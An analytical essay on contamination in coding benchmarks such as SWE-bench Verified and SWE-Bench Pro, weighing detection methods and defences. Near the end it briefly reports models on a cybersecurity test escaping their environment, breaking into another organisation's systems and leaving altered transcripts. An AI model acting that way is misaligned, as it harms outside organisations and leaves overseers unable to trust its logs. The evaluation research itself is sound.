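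The team ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release to rule out the possibility that the disguise itself made tasks harder. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. If the disguise made tasks harder in general, the score should have fallen here too.

This check is too small to settle the question. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.4-mini solved by about 24%. The model solved 19 tasks on the newer set, so a proportional loss there would be four or five tasks. Ordinary variation between runs could easily hide a difference that small. The check also covers only one model, which is not the one with the largest drop.

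The team could test more directly whether memory causes the drop, because it already has data on which SWE-bench Verified tasks each model could recall and which ones the model solved in disguised form. If memory is the cause, scores should fall much more on the recalled tasks than on others of similar difficulty.

### Removing tasks whose fixes were public

Wu and colleagues identify suspect tasks mainly from the repository's history. Their tool, BenchChecker, flags a task if the model probably trained on the repository and the fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff.

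The first stage tests whether the model knows the repository. The software looks for pieces of code that occur several times in the project, contain a word that is rare elsewhere, and give few clues to that word. It shows the model the beginning and checks whether it can supply the rare word. Some guesses will be right by luck, so it calculates how likely the result would be for a model that had not seen the project:

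p = probability of at least k correct answers in n attempts, if each has a chance P₀ of being a lucky guess

For Python projects, setting the probability of a lucky correct answer (P₀) to about 0.08 worked best. At that rate, a model would get about four of 50 answers right by luck, and the probability of it getting 10 or more right is roughly 0.006. A score of 10 is therefore strong evidence that the model trained on the project or on copied parts of it. Every closed model in the study scored high enough to pass this test for every repository in SWE-bench Verified and in the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench.

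In the second stage, which doesn't involve the model, the software checks whether the last version of the repository before the training cutoff contains each part of the gold patch, allowing for small rewrites. If the comparison is unclear, it puts the later code into the old repository and runs the task's tests.

Wu and colleagues tested BenchChecker on three open models and compared its verdicts with The Stack v2. Given one contaminated and one clean task from SWE-bench Verified, it ranks the contaminated one as more suspicious at least about 94% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that BenchChecker can detect whether a fix was in the training data, but not whether the model has memorized it. All ten leading submissions failed 30 of the tasks whose fixes were probably in the models' training data, most often because they looked for the bug in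 the wrong place.

For Claude 4 models, BenchChecker flags 326 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Removing the flagged tasks lowered the score of the agent OpenHands, running on Claude Sonnet 4, from 70.4% to 62.1% on the remaining 174. This relative drop of 11.8% was the largest among the ten leading submissions.

Part of that drop comes from a change in difficulty. Nearly all of SWE-bench Verified is older than the models' cutoffs, so a task usually counts as clean because the project later changed or deleted the repaired code. Every part of the gold patch has to survive for a task to be flagged, and a large patch has more parts that can change. The remaining tasks are therefore harder on average:

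| Estimated time to fix | All tasks | Solved | Tasks kept | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 85% | 57 | 75% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 261 | 66% | 91 | 65% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 33% | 25 | 24% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33% | 1 | 0% |

If the agent had kept its original success rate in each row, it would have scored 67.3% on the 174 remaining tasks. The harder mix of tasks therefore explains about 3 of the 8.3 points, leaving about 5 that could come from memory. Even 5 points may be too high, because tasks within a row also vary in difficulty.

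Wu and colleagues emphasise that scores fell by more than 20% on tasks of one to four hours, and suggest that models rely more on memory when bugs are harder. But only 25 of those tasks remain, so one more solved task would raise this agent's score on them from 24% to 28% and cut the relative drop from 28% to 16%.

The largest relative drop in success rate on Multi-SWE-bench was 55.9%, for the agent SWE-agent running on Llama 4. It solved 20 of all 128 tasks (15.6%) and 4 of the 58 that remained (6.9%). The mix of difficulty explains almost none of this drop, since the agent's original success rates at each difficulty level would have given 15.0% on the remaining tasks. The gap is fairly large even for so few tasks, but it is the most extreme of ten results and depends on four solved tasks. Success rates for the other nine submissions fell by between 10% and 34%.

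The effect also seems to shrink with newer models. On SWE-bench Verified, the relative drop was 42.5% for the best submission using GPT-4, a 2023 model, and between 5% and 15% for those using models released in 2025. Wu and colleagues attribute this to improving generalisation. That is plausible, but a relative drop also exaggerates changes in a low score. A weak model solves mostly easy tasks, which BenchChecker removes more often.

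### Comparing passing patches with the real fix

If a model copied the developers' solution, its patch should look like theirs. Comparing the two requires only the patches, but Wu and colleagues explain why they avoided this check. A model can arrive at the same patch from the clues in the issue, which makes contamination look worse than it is. It can also remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently, in which case the comparison misses the contamination.

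Raghavendra and colleagues used this check on SWE Atlas. They took the patches that passed and measured how many added lines they shared with the reference solution, using Jaccard similarity:

similarity = lines in both patches / lines in either patch

On the refactoring tasks, where an agent reorganises code without changing what it does, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On the test-writing tasks, it was between 0.08 and 0.11 for the models checked. Raghavendra and colleagues expected memorised solutions to cluster near 1 and saw no such cluster, so they report no clear evidence of memorisation.

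The refactoring patches share more of their added lines with the reference than the reported third to a half. If two patches each add 20 lines and have 10 in common, they share half their lines, but their similarity is 10/30, or 0.33, because they contain 30 distinct lines between them. For patches of equal length, similarities of 0.35 and 0.51 mean that about 52% and 68% of the lines match.

That still doesn't suggest copying. Refactoring often moves existing code to another file, and the moved lines then count as additions in both patches. Almost two thirds of the tasks also specify the interface that the new code must have. The low similarity for tests is more informative, since people can write a test in many ways and a close match would be suspicious. But an average can hide copied patches. If 40% were exact copies and the rest had a similarity of 0.18, the average would also be about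 0.51. The number of patches with a similarity above 0.9, for example, would be more useful.

Yan and colleagues went further with DDBench by examining individual matches. Of 204 passing patches, 44 had no line in common with the developers' fix. Most of the others overlapped only partly. That left 53 close matches, about a quarter of the total:

- 38 were logically equivalent to the fix, but not identical.
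- 10 contained only part of the fix.
- 5 contained the whole fix and additional changes.

The team then read the records of those 53 runs. Forty-seven came from six bugs that allow few natural repairs, so models working independently would probably write similar code. In the other six runs, the repair was broader than the original. Reading the records is a much better check than an average because it accounts for how many reasonable solutions each bug has. But if a bug has only one natural repair, comparing patches cannot show whether a model remembered the repair or wrote it independently.

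Yan and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how often models fixed a bug and the bug's date (−0.109) or the project's number of stars (0.014). With at most 60 bugs, the true correlation with date could be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.15. A bug's date also matters mainly relative to each model's training cutoff. If a model could have trained on all of the fixes, the difference between an old fix and a recent one may be small.

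### When the check removes solved tasks

A laboratory may flag suspicious tasks and then recalculate the score without them. If the check examines only passing patches, the score has to fall. A model that solves s of n tasks, f of them flagged, has a new score of:

(s − f) / (n − f)

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, and 20 of its patches closely resemble the gold patch. Removing those 20 tasks lowers its score from 80% to 60/80, or 75%. The score would fall by five points even if the model worked out every solution by itself, because this check removes only tasks that the model solved. A fair report would therefore compare the drop with the drop from removing the same number of solved tasks of similar difficulty.

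BenchChecker avoids this problem because it ignores whether the model solved the task. Recall probes can avoid it too, if researchers run them on every task. Both methods can still flag mostly easy tasks, since short fixes are easier to memorize and more likely to remain in the code. A model trained before the fixes appeared would be a useful control. If its score also fell when the flagged tasks were removed, that much of the tested model's drop would come from difficulty.

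Anthropic screens its own results for memorisation. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes a footnote from the Claude Opus 4.7 announcement, which says that the screens flagged some of the SWE-bench problems and that, with those problems excluded, the model's "margin of improvement over Opus 4.6 holds". According to the post, Anthropic reported a score of 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and did not identify the flagged problems.

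Raghavendra and colleagues instead write that, in the same announcement, Anthropic left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. The quoted footnote describes a separate comparison of two Claude models, so it doesn't support that reading.

The margin between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could be stable even if both scores were too high, for example if memory added five points to each. A stable margin also doesn't show whether the lead over GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6%, is real. The blog post goes too far in calling that lead unreal, because outsiders don't have a list of the flagged problems and can't calculate whether the lead would grow or shrink without them. Publishing the list, along with the results of both models in that comparison on the remaining tasks, would make the calculation possible.

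### Text overlap and likelihood

Older methods measure how predictable a benchmark's code is to a model. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) applied two of them to open models. The first has the model continue a file and counts how often its next five tokens exactly match those in the file. The second calculates the negative log-likelihood from the probability the model gives to each token of the real file. This value is close to zero if the text is very predictable to the model.

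The clearest case of memorisation was codegen-multi, a model with a 2022 cutoff, on Defects4J, an old set of Java bugs. It matched 82% of the five-token sequences, and in one example it reproduced the rest of a repaired function, including the comments. Its negative log-likelihood was 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% per token, compared with about 43% on new Java projects. Llama 3.1, which had trained on far more text, showed little sign of memorisation.

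Code is repetitive, so these figures need a baseline. Even on new repositories, models matched about 47% of the sequences on average. Exact matching is also sensitive to formatting. In one case, it counted correct code from Llama 3.1 as wrong because of an extra line break.

For repair tasks, the bigger problem is that a fixed file is nearly the same as the faulty one, so a model trained only on the old version can predict most of the new one. Wu and colleagues applied four likelihood-based tests to the patches in SWE-bench Verified, and the results were close to guessing. One gold patch changes a single value from 1 to "right", and the tests gave almost the same result before and after the change. Most of these tests also need the model's token probabilities, which companies generally don't provide in full for the leading closed models.

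### What this means for E2EDev

Liu and colleagues don't list a contamination check among E2EDev's parts. The projects come from popular public repositories, so models have probably trained on the original source code. Later models may also have seen the requirements and tests, since the benchmark is on GitHub.

The design gives some protection against memorization because the tests find buttons and other components by names that the agents added during pre-annotation. An exact copy of an original project would lack those names and fail. A model could still reproduce the project from memory and add the required names. It might also have memorized details that the requirements leave out, such as how a calculator handles unusual input.

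File location and patch similarity don't apply, because the model writes the whole application rather than a patch. Researchers could instead compare the generated applications with the original source code and look for shared details that the requirements don't explain, such as identical comments, unusual variable names or bugs. They would also need a baseline for this comparison, because two tic-tac-toe games can look alike even when written independently.

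## Ways to limit contamination and how well they hold

Contamination is hard to measure after it happens, so many benchmark builders try to prevent it. They collect tasks that are newer than the model, choose code that model developers may avoid training on, keep tasks private, or write new ones. Each method prevents only some of the ways a model can get the answers.

### Tasks newer than the model

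A model can't have trained on a fix that didn't exist when its training data ended. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live therefore keep collecting new issues. For the first release of SWE-bench-Live, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,319 tasks from issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025. Badertdinov and colleagues used the SWE-rebench pipeline to build a benchmark of 294 tasks from 169 repositories. Their leaderboard marks any result that includes issues opened before the model's release.

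Both teams use the issue's date, a cautious choice because developers normally write the fix after someone reports the problem.

Dates can also help to estimate how much contamination raises a score. Suppose a model's training data ends on 30 June. It solves 60 of 100 tasks from January to June, and 48 of 100 from July to December. The drop of 12 points could come from contamination, but the later tasks might also be harder. An older model whose training data ended the previous December can't have seen either set of fixes. If it solves 40 of the earlier tasks and 34 of the later ones, its drop of 6 points must have another cause:

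estimated contamination = newer model's drop − older model's drop = 12 − 6 = 6 points

This assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points. The samples are also small. With 100 tasks in each half, the 95% margin of error on the 12-point drop alone is about 14 points.

Badertdinov and colleagues published scores that allow a similar calculation. They ran each model five times on tasks from January 2025 and on tasks from March and April. Four models from 2024, which could not have trained on either set, scored 0.5 to 3 points higher on the later tasks, so those tasks were probably no harder. GPT-4.1 was the only model whose score fell noticeably, from 31.1% to 26.7%.

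The drop is weak evidence of contamination. Judging from the published percentages, the first set had only 117 tasks and the second 105. GPT-4.1 came out on 14 April, so most of the later tasks also predate its release. Contamination would explain the drop only if the model had trained on more of the January fixes than of the later ones. With 13 model configurations in the table, one could easily fall by this much by chance.

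### What else changes with the date

The difficulty of new tasks can vary from month to month. On SWE-bench-Live, the agent OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of tasks whose gold patch changed fewer than five lines in one file, but less than 10% of those whose patch changed three or more files or over 100 lines. Suppose an agent solves 48% of small tasks and 8% of large ones. If the share of small tasks falls from half to 30%, its score falls from 28% to 20%, even if it has memorized none of the tasks.

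Comparing a new benchmark with an old one has the same problem. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live under identical settings. Zhang and colleagues say models may be overfitted to the older benchmark. However, the median gold patch in SWE-bench-Live has 24 lines, compared with about 15 in the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI's reviewers had removed many unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Both differences would make the SWE-bench-Live score lower even without contamination.

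The results by date are more informative. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench-Live was fairly stable across tasks from early 2024 to early 2025, with a slight dip in the last quarter of 2024 and a recovery in the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so it could have trained on many of the older fixes but few of the newest. If remembering fixes had raised its score much, its success rate should have dropped on the newest tasks and stayed lower. A drop could have been hidden if the newest tasks were easier, but these results show no sign of a large effect.

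A recent issue can still come from a repository the model knows well, so selecting tasks by date doesn't remove this familiarity. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) measured it with the file-location test. On SWE-bench-Live, the agent solved about 23% of the 216 tasks from repositories in the original SWE-bench and 19% of the other 1,103. The familiar repositories might be expected to be harder because they are larger, averaging 744 files compared with 383. However, the result is weak evidence that familiarity helps, because the 95% margin of error on the four-point difference is about six points.

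The model's training cutoff may be uncertain, because a developer may publish only the month or use newer material in a later stage of training. Using only tasks created after the model's release, as SWE-rebench does, avoids this problem but leaves fewer tasks. With either date, tasks that are new to one model may be too old to test a later one. Every task in the first release of SWE-bench-Live, for example, could be in the training data of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which runs to July 2025. The 294 SWE-rebench tasks are also part of a public dataset that the team released for training models, so developers may have deliberately trained later models on them.

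### Less time for human review

Suppose a developer releases a model in June with a training cutoff in January. Only tasks created after January are new to the model, and builders need to find them, set them up and check them before the next model makes them out of date. Zhang and colleagues want to maintain SWE-bench-Live with as little manual work as possible, ideally none.

Human review would be affordable at that scale. SWE-bench-Live's first release averages about 84 tasks a month, and Scale AI's engineers took about two hours to review each flagged task when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro. At that rate, reviewing each new SWE-bench-Live task once would take about 170 hours a month, which is one engineer working full time. Three independent reviews of each task, as OpenAI had for SWE-bench Verified, would need three full-time engineers for as long as the benchmark continued. A single review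 of the 21,336 tasks in the full SWE-rebench dataset would take one person more than 20 years.

Badertdinov and colleagues therefore had a model label the tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model, on the labels from OpenAI's reviewers, then tested it on 413 labels for each question that they had kept out of its training. A useful comparison is a program that always gives the more common answer:

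| Question | Model's accuracy | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the issue clear enough? | 79% | 80% |
| Do the tests accept valid solutions? | 67% | 56% |
| Would the fix take more than an hour? | 81% | 76% |

Much like SPICE, the model judges issue clarity no better than a program that calls every issue clear. It does better on the tests but is still wrong about a third of them. The labels come with the dataset so that users can filter it, and the team acknowledges that some tasks may be badly described or impossible to solve from the issue alone. Such tasks would make scores lower than on a benchmark checked by people, which is another reason not to attribute the gap between SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Verified to contamination. DeepSeek's V3 model from March 2025, for example, scored 21.3% on SWE-rebench and 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified.

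E2EDevBench is a compromise between recency and human review. Its builders sampled ten Python projects from each quarter between early 2024 and early 2025. A model drafted the requirements, and *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* reports that people reviewed and revised every draft. Reviewing ten projects a quarter is manageable, but a set of 50 gives imprecise scores, and only the most recent projects are new to a current model. A builder could also review a random sample of each month's tasks by hand to estimate how many are faulty, though this would not fix the tasks outside the sample.

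### Copyleft licences

Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, let anyone copy and change the code but require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence. Deng and colleagues used only projects with strong copyleft licences for the public and held-out parts of SWE-Bench Pro. They expected the legal risk to discourage companies from training proprietary models on this code.

There is little public evidence that companies exclude GPL-licensed code from training data, and at least one example suggests that the licence does little to keep code out. Pylint, which supplies tasks to SWE-bench Verified, has a GPL licence, according to Zhang and colleagues' repository list. When Wu and colleagues tested whether models knew the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, every closed model passed the test for every repository, including Pylint. The models might have learned Pylint's code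 from copies in other projects. Pylint is also unusually popular, so the licence might protect a lesser-known project better.

A copyleft licence sets conditions on uses that copyright law would otherwise forbid. If a court decides that training a model doesn't need the copyright holder's permission, those conditions may not apply to training.

When OpenAI probed models for leaked answers, it found rarer and milder contamination for SWE-Bench Pro than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model produced a complete gold patch for SWE-Bench Pro. This fits the idea that some companies exclude copyleft code from training data, but it could also be because SWE-Bench Pro has longer patches and people have had less time to copy and discuss it. A better test of the idea would compare copyleft projects with other projects of similar age, popularity and patch size.

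A company that excludes copyleft repositories could still collect their code from somewhere else, because the GPL allows copying and a copy may lack the licence file that a filter looks for. *AgentSeal*, a self-published audit, found text from the gold patches of 234 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks (32%) in other public repositories. The audit has no dates for these copies, and some are probably forks or copies of the benchmark itself, so 32% is not a contamination rate. It also reports that 76 of the source repositories are probably in a large training collection, but the public tasks come from only 11 repositories, so that figure must count something else or be wrong.

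Requiring a strong copyleft licence also excludes most projects. Only eight of the 93 repositories in SWE-bench-Live have the GPL or a similar licence, and they supply 7% of the tasks.

### Held-out tasks

SWE-Bench Pro also has 858 held-out tasks from 12 public repositories. Deng and colleagues designed them to resemble the public tasks and kept them private. If a model's score rose much faster on the public tasks than on the private ones, its developer might have trained on the public tasks or tuned the agent to them.

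Deng and colleagues have kept secret which fixes they chose for the held-out set, the rewritten descriptions and the final selection of tests. The held-out set still can't rule out all contamination, because the repositories and fixes are public and a model could have trained on any of the fixes.

Deng and colleagues also say on their leaderboard that they will not publish results for the held-out tasks there, so outsiders can't use those tasks to check a suspicious public score. Publishing only each model's average score would reveal very little about the tasks.

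### Commercial code

The other 276 private tasks come from code that Deng and colleagues bought from start-ups. The code has never been on the public web, so a model is unlikely to have trained on it and can't find the fix by searching.

Scores on the public and commercial tasks are comparable only if the models had the same limits. In the paper, the commercial scores come just after public scores of up to 43.6%. According to the project page of Deng and colleagues, runs with such scores allowed 250 turns and had no cost limit. The paper's appendix has a second set of public scores, from runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. These are a better match for the commercial scores, which the leaderboard also compares with limited runs.

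| Model | Public, 250 turns | Public, 50 turns | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 41.8% | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | – | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 9.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4's gap is 8.5 points in the matched comparison, not the almost 34 points that the wrong comparison gives. The matched gaps are still large for some models, and the order of the top two changes. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a much stronger model, also shows a gap, scoring 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the commercial ones on Deng and colleagues' leaderboards.

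Contamination could explain part of this, but so could difficulty. On some public repositories, every model solves less than 10% of the tasks, while on others certain models solve more than half, so a different set of 18 codebases could easily be several points harder. Start-up code may also have less documentation, and the model won't have read years of public discussion about it. That is a disadvantage in everyday work too, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the public one was wrong.

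Faulty tasks could also explain a gap between scores on the public and commercial sets. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, and outsiders can't check whether the share in the commercial set is higher or lower. A model that solves 80% of sound tasks and no broken ones would score 56% on a set with 30% broken tasks and 48% on a set with 40%, an eight-point difference unrelated to memorization.

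The main drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't check them for faults. OpenAI, Datacurve and others found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro by reading the public tasks and the patches that failed them, and Scale AI later repaired or discarded hundreds of them. Only someone with access could check the private commercial set this way. Builders could reduce this problem by letting a few independent auditors inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish how many are broken.

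### Real-SWE

A more recent benchmark uses only private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from production codebases that the company licensed from other businesses, including a financial service and an event-invitation app with over 200,000 users. In one task, every invoice is going out without tax, and the agent has to add the right tax for each business, leave exempt customers untaxed, and report completed sales to a tax service.

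Specific Labs tested eight models, running each one eight times per task. All but one of the models ran in a coding agent from their own developer. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, succeeding in 31 of 80 runs (38.8%), followed by GPT-6 Astra with 27 (33.8%).

Repeating a task eight times shows how consistently a model solves it, but not how the model would do on other tasks. If a model nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, its average over ten tasks can easily be 20 points away from its average over a much larger set. The results show that current models often fail on this kind of work, but they don't reliably show which leading model is best.

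The company requires every behaviour the tests check to be stated in the instruction or reasonably easy to discover. The rule is sensible, but OpenAI's reviewers often disagreed about what counts as reasonable, and outsiders can't judge that here without the code and tests.

### New tasks for public code

Builders can also have experts invent a change to a public project. The code is realistic and anyone can inspect it, but no fix exists that a model could have memorised. Datacurve commissioned the tasks in DeepSWE this way. After withdrawing its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI said it hoped others would develop new benchmarks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

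OpenAI describes privately written tasks as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. For example, FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 tasks, which adds up to over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Avoiding contamination isn't the only benefit of that time, because it also produces better tests.

The model may still know the project well, as with any public repository. The project's own developers may later add the same feature, so a future model could learn a similar solution from the repository. If the builders publish the tasks with their solutions, the benchmark becomes as exposed to contamination as any other public benchmark.

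### Canary strings and passwords

A canary string is a unique piece of text that builders put in every file of a benchmark, which takes almost no effort. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can later reproduce the string, its training data probably included at least one marked file.

A canary string works only if developers look for it and copies keep it. Someone who reposts a task in a forum or converts the benchmark to another format may leave it out. Builders also can't add the string to the original repository. In SWE-bench, the string could mark the benchmark's copy of a Django fix, but not the fix in Django itself.

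Builders can protect tasks from automatic collection by publishing them in an encrypted file with the password stated next to it, so a person can open the file but an ordinary web crawler won't. This protection ends once somebody uploads the unpacked files. OpenAI recommends that builders post benchmarks carefully, for example with passwords, and that developers strictly filter out files with canary strings.

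Both methods suit E2EDev better than SWE-bench. E2EDev's requirements and test scripts were new when Liu and colleagues released them, so a model could find them mainly in the benchmark's own files. The source code of the 46 applications would remain public with either method.

### Stopping answers during the test

If a task comes from a real change to a public project, an agent with internet access can look up the fix, even if the task is only a week old. The test environment therefore needs to block network access and contain no later version of the project.

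In *Towards more realistic evaluation of LLM-based code generation*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how using the wrong version of a project affects scores. They had seven models write 400 functions in Python and Java, drawing either on the project as it was just before the developers wrote the function or on its latest version. Using the latest version inflated scores by 10% to 61%.

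Later code can serve as a template for the function a model has to write. For example, the function register_lookup dates from 2019, and developers added the very similar register_instance_lookup in 2022. A model that has to write the first function can copy most of it from the second. The models tested were much weaker than current ones and did not work as agents, so the size of the effect may be different today.

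Removing later versions of the code means deleting the later commits from the repository's history as well as restoring the old files. Blocking network access makes the task less realistic, because programmers normally look things up. Neither measure affects what a model memorized during training.

### Publishing tasks that models can't learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, a position paper from May 2026, criticises most of these methods. Private tasks make independent checks harder. Constantly renewing a benchmark takes a lot of work and makes results hard to compare over time. Rewording or removing leaked items tends to make a benchmark less useful. Even restricted releases can reach training data indirectly.

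It proposes publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but not train on. When a model reads a question, it turns the text into lists of numbers and uses those to write its answer. Builders would publish some of these numbers instead of the text. A model can continue from them, but ordinary training needs the original words. Evaluators would use a mathematical conversion to adapt the numbers to other models. The paper sets three conditions:

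- Nobody can recover the original text at a reasonable cost.
- The model gives about the same answer as it would to the original text.
- Evaluators can convert the question for use with other models.

The first two conditions seem hard to combine. If a model can answer questions about a hidden text, someone could try asking it to repeat the text.

The idea also fits repair tasks badly, because an agent needs ordinary readable code to search files, edit them and run programs. The paper proposes publishing the answers as plain text because they mean little without the questions. That may be true of a multiple-choice answer, but a gold patch names the file and shows the exact change. For a task from a public project, the fix would be in the repository anyway.

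### Five kinds of contamination

In August 2026, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sorted contamination by which defences fail to stop it. They use the word more broadly than usual, to include answers that a model finds during the test. Applied to coding benchmarks, their five types are:

- **Direct:** the model trained on the benchmark's own tasks or answers, such as a copy of SWE-bench. Keeping the benchmark private prevents this.
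- **Derivative:** the model trained on the material that the builders used, such as the project's repository. Builders have to control where their material comes from.
- **Temporal:** the training data includes what happened later, such as the fix for an issue that was open when somebody described it. Tasks newer than the training cutoff prevent this.
- **Distributional:** the task is new, but the model has practised on many like it. Builders can check for this by changing details that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the score falls, as SchrodingerRepo does.
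- **Acquired:** the model gets the answer during the test, from the environment or the web, or by breaking out of the environment. Isolation and a review of the agent's actions help.

Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set prevents only the direct type of contamination. For example, SWE-Bench Pro's held-out tasks have fixes in public repositories. The commercial tasks are better protected, but only because the underlying code is also private. Fresh tasks can avoid the first three types of contamination, but a model trained on thousands of similar repair tasks may still have an advantage.

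The last type depends on the individual run, so a builder can't guarantee that a benchmark is free of it. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test with relaxed safety settings escaped from their environment and broke into another organisation's systems. Accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. Investigators also found altered transcripts, so a log of an agent's actions isn't always enough to show what it did.

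The categories work better as a checklist than as a precise classification. For example, a developer's fix for a public issue could count as derivative or temporal. When two outside coders applied the team's questions to 29 documents about AI evaluations, their median agreement (weighted kappa) was only 0.21. They mostly disagreed about when a question applied. None of the 41 documents in the full set addressed all five types.

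| Defence | Route it blocks | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks newer than the training cutoff | Training on the fix | Later models can train on it, and agents can find it online |
| Copyleft code | Training on the repository, if developers respect the licence | Closed models appear to know Pylint's code despite its GPL licence |
| Held-out tasks from public code | Training on the benchmark's own files | The original fixes are public |
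| Private commercial code | Training on the code or finding the fix online | Outsiders can't check the tasks or explain a lower score |
| New tasks for public code | Training on an existing fix | The project may be familiar, and published solutions can spread |
| Canary strings | Training on marked files | Copies may lose the string, and the original repository never had it |
| Password-protected files | Automatic collection of the benchmark | Anyone can repost the unpacked files |
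| No network and no later commits | Looking up the fix during the test | The model may remember the fix or escape the environment |
| Disguised repositories | Recognising familiar names and code | The disguise may also make the code harder to understand |
| Questions published as model data | Training on the text of the questions | Agents need readable code, and the fix may be public |
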